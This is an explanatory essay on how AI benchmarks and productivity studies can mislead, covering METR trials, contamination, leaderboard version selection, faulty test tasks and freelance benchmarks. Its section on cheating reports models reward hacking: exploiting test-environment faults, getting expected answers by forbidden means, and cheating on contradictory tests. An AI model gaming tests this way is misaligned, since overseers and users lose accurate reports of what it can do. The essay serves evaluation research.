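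Sixteen people are a small sample, and the uncertainty range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because the programmers knew their code very well and the projects had strict quality standards. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings and interviews among other evidence. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and unclear evidence on the other ten. They stress that the result does not imply that AI tools are useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to speed up the same people.

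These limits apply more to the slowdown than to the programmers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up. AI might have saved time in another setting, but the programmers' impressions would still be doubtful evidence of how much. Here they mistook a slowdown for a speedup, even though they knew the work better than almost anyone.

A user's report may also leave out problems for other people. A developer could truthfully say she writes code faster, for example, while her colleagues spend longer checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted them. It compares the survey with activity records from Faros AI, which showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing their code. By May 2026 the records covered 22,000 developers. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer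 and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains.

### The trial that developers didn't want to join

The 2025 trial tested tools that are now old. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate is 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

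METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people who like AI tools most had become unwilling to give them up for half their work. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

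If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the trial will measure too small a saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also had trouble measuring time, since some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to estimate what the trial missed. It puts the time saving at about 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large effects.

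People still quoted the most favourable number. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% was the estimate for ten returning programmers, and the posts left out its range and METR's warning that the data were only "very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

A developer who turns down $50 an hour to keep using AI clearly values it, and that refusal is harder to fake than an enthusiastic post. But the developer may value AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One programmer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Relying partly on conversations like this, METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The first trial gave METR good reason not to accept developers' own estimates of the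 speedup.

### Early warnings and stories of failure

The best argument for taking anecdotes seriously is that they can be available before any benchmark exists. Existing coding benchmarks did not test whether an agent could get an app through Apple's review, and CRUX #1 answered that question with one run. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer could use the same method to submit apps in bulk. The setup takes a person about eight hours, but a spammer has to do it only once. If each further submission costs $25, even a mediocre success rate could be a problem for Apple, so it was sensible to warn the company before anyone had measured the rate.

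Anecdotes also become more important as models outgrow the available tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, which states that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". When a model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, an unusual success can show abilities that the benchmark can't, provided that somebody investigates how the success came about.

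Sceptics select their examples too. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in an office, with real customers and real money. The magazine *Futurism* ran a headline describing the AI as going bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish. Kapoor and colleagues also report in their survey that the shop made a weekly profit in its second phase, although customers could still talk the agent into giving away stock. More people will have heard about the bankruptcy than the modest profit, because it makes a much better story.

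In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) raises the same concern about its own result, that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are not generally capable or useful. It had recently published other research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours.

A single failure is as weak a basis for estimating a success rate as a single success. Astra solved Erdős problem 571 in one of three attempts. If its true success rate is one in three, a mathematician who tries twice has a 44% chance of seeing it fail both times, and may honestly report that Astra can't solve the problem. Failures also go out of date. Once a model has produced a valid proof, it remains true that a model can do so, but a failure in early 2025 doesn't show whether a newer model, or the same one with a better harness, would fail at the same task.

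## How can a benchmark score rise without a matching rise in ability?

Even when every failure counts, a new model can outscore an older one without being better at the work. The simplest reason is that its training data included the answers.

### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available along with their solutions. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or in material the model can look up during the test. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked six multiple-choice benchmarks and found contamination of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Models generally did much better on the contaminated questions in two of them, ARC and HellaSwag. Contamination made little difference on MMLU, a test of many school and university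 subjects. The amount of contamination is therefore a poor predictor of how much it raises a score.

A better way to measure the effect is to write a second test that is as hard as the first and that no model has seen. A model should score about the same on both unless it remembers answers to the first, in which case it will do worse on the second. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers looked at three of the old problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 new problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

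If the new problems were harder, every model would seem to have memorised the old ones. To check for this, the researchers asked people to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. People chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

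The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points on tests of this size. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

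The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were so good at arithmetic that remembering some answers didn't help. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. If the second explanation is right, contamination distorts scores most while a benchmark is still hard, which is also when it gets the most attention.

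SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 public software projects, was still hard for leading models in 2025. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, rated its contamination risk as high because nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django, and half of the bugs date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI confirmed the contamination in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, each of the three could recall the original programmers' fix or details of the task description word for word. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number.

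OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, and stopped reporting them. The audit is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, because OpenAI had no matched set of new tasks for comparison.

### Answers on the web

A model with internet access can find the answers during the test even if its training data contained none of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that answers questions by searching the web in many steps. They gave it six sets of medical questions and recorded every page it opened.

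The agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on medical exams. Older sets leak more because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another old set.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination of this kind can raise scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate is based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149, but 20.8% on those where its searches had not turned up pages linked to a benchmark. That gap is about six correct answers, and the agent had found the answer itself to only three questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same comparison gives the opposite result, perhaps because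 the agent searches longer when a question is hard.

A better estimate comes from MedMCQA, where the agent was right 97.5% of the time when it had found the answer and 84.4% when its searches had only turned up links to benchmark pages. If the two groups were equally hard, finding the answers to a quarter of the questions added about 3 points to the total score.

An agent that finds information already on a website can be useful to a doctor, but its score is a poor measure of how well it would reason about a patient whose case nobody has written up. To measure that, Wang and colleagues recommend blocking the agent from pages that contain the benchmark and publishing its searches so that others can check them.

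### Training for the test

Keeping a test secret prevents both kinds of leak, but a developer can still train for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both need tasks with exact instructions and automatic grading. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. They mention Harbor, a platform for testing agents that is also used to train them.

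Suppose a private benchmark tests whether a model can fix 100 bugs in the code that applies discounts in online shops. A developer who has never seen these bugs can pay programmers to plant 10,000 similar ones in other shops' code, then train a model to fix them. The model's score will rise even though the benchmark never leaked. The model will have become better at fixing clearly described discount bugs, but it may be no better at working out what a complaining customer means or at designing a new checkout.

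Training a model on questions like those in a benchmark can raise its score without helping much on other work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers trained a model several times on the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks.

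LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model to judge the answers, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained in this way would gain as much with human voters. The experiment is evidence that practice can raise one score far more than others, but it is weaker evidence of how much anyone has gained on the Arena.

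In April 2025 Meta submitted a specially adapted version of Llama 4 Maverick to the LMArena leaderboard, not the version it had released for download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

### Submitting many versions

The Arena turns votes into scores with a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. If models A and B have the scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

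1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means that it wins 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and Google tested ten. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the company that tested 27 versions then took second place with the one it released.

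This is the winner's curse again, with votes in place of test tasks. To see how much it matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the practice, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

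LMArena replied that the simulation has nothing to do with the real website, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 evenly split votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good versions will on average score 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes per version, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

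The operators also point out that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because such chance differences cause the winner's curse. Their better argument is that votes cast after a model's release gradually move its score back towards the true value, since nobody selected the model on the basis of those votes.

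New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing between versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be chance, but a company that repeats this with dozens of versions will learn which one the Arena's voters like best. Its score will accurately measure its popularity with those voters, even if it is no better than the others for most work. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply didn't address companies' freedom to choose between versions.

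Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the operators were defending their own website. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions of a model and see the results privately. The website now marks a model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release. This warns readers that an early score may be partly luck, but not that the company may have chosen the version that was most popular in testing.

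### Cheating on the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. It has made at least one recent model almost impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model exploited faults in the test environment and used methods the instructions ruled out, for example to get information about the expected answers.

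METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) at which it would succeed half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
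| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few attempts can greatly change estimates in that range.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, or too lenient, because any cheating METR didn't notice still counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure, which counts cheating as success, is the least useful to a buyer, who wants a program that works rather than one that only passes the tests.

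METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

Cheating is easier to measure when a task has no honest solution. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. The rate is probably lower on tasks a model can solve honestly. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could get different scores from the same model even if they treat cheating the same way.

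### Tasks with mistakes in them

Mistakes in a benchmark's tasks can push a score up or down. OpenAI looked for such mistakes in 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required something the task description didn't mention. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

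These results imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score 84%. To score 90%, it would have to pass at least 32 of the faulty tasks, which it should fail. A teacher would be similarly suspicious of a student whose answer matched a misprint in the answer key. Tests that reject correct work therefore lower honest scores and make very high scores less believable.

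GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which made the company suspect that the model had seen the answers. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. But a model can sometimes guess a hidden requirement from the style of the surrounding code, so passing a faulty task doesn't always mean that it has seen the answer.

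OpenAI's audit was likely to miss tests that are too easy, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Even so, its results imply that the benchmark's overall error rate is at least 16%. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated the rate at 5% to 10% after examining 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Human engineers reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the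 filter had passed.

Some of these mistakes raise scores. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. Project maintainers would also reject some repairs that pass sound tests. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, mostly had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. If no model could pass those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either the engineers judged the tasks too harshly or some models met requirements that the instructions didn't state. Prior exposure to the tasks may explain part of this, although OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

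Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem when the official answer is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

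The corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. The old scores were therefore too low, and anyone who compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second will overestimate the progress between them. Epoch has tested a selection of notable models on the corrected version so that their scores can be compared fairly.

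### Gains that memorisation cannot explain

Scores start low on new tests but usually rise, whereas they should stay low if models had only memorised old tests. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Kapoor and colleagues list several well-known benchmarks that have needed successors within the past two years, and report that scores on the successors are already approaching their limits.

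Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, and models that do well on one usually do well on others. Remembering the answers to a coding test doesn't help a model with medical questions, so something more general must be improving. METR relied on this pattern when it used GPT-5.6 Sol's other scores to judge whether a time horizon of 270 hours was plausible. The pattern is weaker evidence against training for the test than against contamination, because a large developer can train its models for dozens of tests at once.

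Albayaydh and colleagues find substantial and credible gains in choosing the right tool for a single step, in short web tasks and in narrow coding tasks. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months, compared with about 78% for people. But they warn that some apparent progress comes from correcting earlier measurement errors.

The clearest evidence against memorisation comes from the unsolved problems in Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Epoch AI notes that, going by published dates, the training data of every model it has tested ended in June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of these problems. GPT-6 Astra therefore can't have learned its proofs from a published solution. It could still have practised on similar problems, because a developer can use Lean's automatic check as a training signal. Models could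 improve rapidly on such proofs while improving much more slowly on work that no program can grade.

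## Does work that passes an automated test meet professional standards?

An automated test can check whether an online shop's basket shows the right price after a bug fix, but it can't easily check whether another programmer will understand the fix a year later. The people who run a software project care about both. In March 2026, METR measured how often AI-written code that passes the tests also satisfies the people who run the project.

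METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for improvements, and gave their main reason.

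### Why METR divided by 68%

The 47 human changes were the original solutions, which the projects had in fact accepted. When the maintainers reviewed them for the study, they accepted only 68%. Reviewers differ in taste, and METR's setup lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on a change. If work that was good enough for the real project had only a 68% chance of acceptance here, it would be unfair to expect 100% from a model. METR therefore calculated

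adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted change ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores are not adjusted, because all the human changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the changes that had passed, or about 40% if we allow for how strictly they judge human work. METR rounds the adjusted share to "roughly half".

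The 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published error range doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects' history and accepted them more readily, which would make the gap look too large.

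METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that the tests reject valid work more often than METR found, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

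### What the maintainers objected to

Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's style. Others damaged code elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the original fault, because a test only covers the cases its author thought of.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without solving the problem. The maintainers accepted hardly any more work from its successor, Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

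On the tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly equal, with 61 and 63 passing changes. The maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse. The difference is clearer when METR converts both kinds of result into time horizons at a 50% success rate:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
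| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, falls from about 50 minutes to about 8, which looks far worse than a 24-point gap in success rate. The success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderately lower rate shortens the time horizon a lot. The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data. METR is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon substantially, but is unsure by how much.

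### One attempt and no feedback

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could probably solve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers also made the standard easier to meet in one respect by agreeing to overlook missing tests, which their projects normally require.

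The study covers one harness and 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, a single strict reviewer could account for much of that spread.

The models are also old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. At that pace, a sevenfold gap amounts to 8 to 17 months of progress. A model from late 2026 may well write acceptable solutions to tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 only passed the tests. But its test scores will have risen too, so they could still be just as far above its acceptance rate. METR compared how fast the two rates rose, but this gave only weak evidence.

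### Bigger changes, worse results

METR had tried a similar comparison before, on harder tasks and with its own staff as reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. The human solutions had taken 1.3 hours on average and changed over 500 lines of code each, compared with about 17 lines in the later study.

The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. The staff inspected 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none were usable by the projects as they stood. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One didn't implement the core of the task correctly.

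Four changes are a very small sample. Even if each had a 50% chance of being acceptable, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Both projects are also large and unusually strict, and the harness was simple.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each of the four passing changes up to standard, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole task. This is a very rough guess by people who didn't write the originals, but it suggests that work which fails a review can still save time if instructing the model and reading its code don't take too long.

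### Would a client pay for it?

Code is unusual in that tests can check it, whereas someone has to look at a video or a floor plan to judge it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from people who had completed them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. In one, the client supplies photographs of a set of earbuds and asks for a 3D model and five animations. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

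Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's. The AI system's work counts as a success if at least two of them decide that it is as good or better and that a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in almost 18%. One incomplete video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The researchers report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

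The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports much higher results. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project. Part of the rise comes from a better setup, which gave the new models up to 24 hours per project, professional software, and a second agent that criticised the work before they submitted it.

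The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge opened the files in real applications, and the researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much work by four earlier systems as the human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice the problem, which current AI systems do badly. The judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them even though its acceptance rates were far too high.

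### Would an expert prefer it?

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval also compares AI work with a professional's, but its results look very different. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim, takes an expert about seven hours.

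An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. At launch, on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the best score in February 2026 as 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals competed with the same share of ties, each would win or tie 57% of the time.

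Two expert graders agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. The grading was also not fully blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

More recent rankings don't compare models with people. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, which Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with a rating of 1866. Brand and Burnham explain that an AI judge in this version compares each model's work only with that of other models. The rating therefore measures how models perform against each other, not whether a client would prefer their work to a professional's.

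### Why 74% and 16% can both be right

An expert who ranks two reports picks the better one even if both need more work, but a client who orders a 3D model with five animations needs all of it to be usable. Suppose an AI model does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 80% of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project is acceptable only about 11% of the time, even though an average of eight parts are acceptable.

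The two benchmarks also contain different work. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which models do well, and the results are usually text or office files. The Remote Labor Index has more video, design and 3D modelling, partly because its evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Models' early successes on it were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection.

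Brand and Burnham also mention the length of the projects as a possible factor, but in the July results, the models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. A model may finish hours of human coding work in minutes but be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

The two benchmarks share no tasks, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much of the difference comes from the grading rule and how much from the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index also has no human baseline equivalent to METR's 68%. If a second freelancer completed the same projects, evaluators would surely prefer the first freelancer's work in some cases, so the highest realistic score is below 100%.

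Both benchmarks are easier than a real job because they give the model all the information it needs at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when they gave models less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that people would delegate more of their work to models with very high scores, but that even these models would not replace whole jobs.

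### From more code to more software

A firm may care less about whether each piece of work is acceptable than about how much more it can deliver. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compares developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier.

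The researchers followed the work through several stages. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together, a pull request asks others to review changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
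| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Agents that work on their own | 658% | 34% | 72% | not measured |

Adding up each column gives the paper's main result, that commits rose by as much as 180% while releases rose by 30%. Only the commit figure includes agents that work on their own, because those agents can't publish releases. For the other two kinds of tool, the fair comparison is about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

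The study wasn't an experiment, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who had started using Docker, a tool without AI, and found that their commits rose by 23% and stayed higher. Even if busy periods caused that whole increase, they would explain only a small part of the effect of AI agents.

### What holds back the releases?

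Even if AI wrote perfect code, the number of releases would grow less than coding speed. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and reviewing, testing and planning take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.4 times as fast and changes nothing else, the team can publish only 30% more releases in the same time.

Demirer and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They treat each stage as a combination of work from the previous stage and human effort, and estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between the two, or how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions. With a value as low as 0.25, a large increase in new code adds little unless people also spend more time reviewing and releasing it.

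Poor code may be part of the problem, because the researchers fitted their model to the drop from stage to stage and had no direct measure of quality. If developers threw away half of the extra code because it was bad, the same drop would show up in the model as a shortage of human effort. The researchers also based the estimate only on autocomplete, a tool from 2022.

Autocomplete does offer some evidence for the bottleneck, though. Developers reject the suggestions they consider bad as they type, yet most of the gain still disappears before release. Quality probably matters more for agents. METR's reviewers wanted 26 minutes of repairs even on work that passed the tests, and those repairs take time from the same people who review and release software. Faros AI's activity records fit both explanations, because review time and bugs both rose steeply.

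The two causes also overlap. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer tells Eastwood that people have to do some of the later steps because AI isn't good at them. Better models could remove that bottleneck, but a slow approval process would remain until the firm changed it. Demirer suggests using smaller teams and moving people to the later stages.

Customers may be a further limit. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or users haven't found them yet.

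## How much of a score comes from the setup around the model?

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, graded by the same rule, when testers give it different instructions, tools, memory or budgets. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

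### What a tester can change

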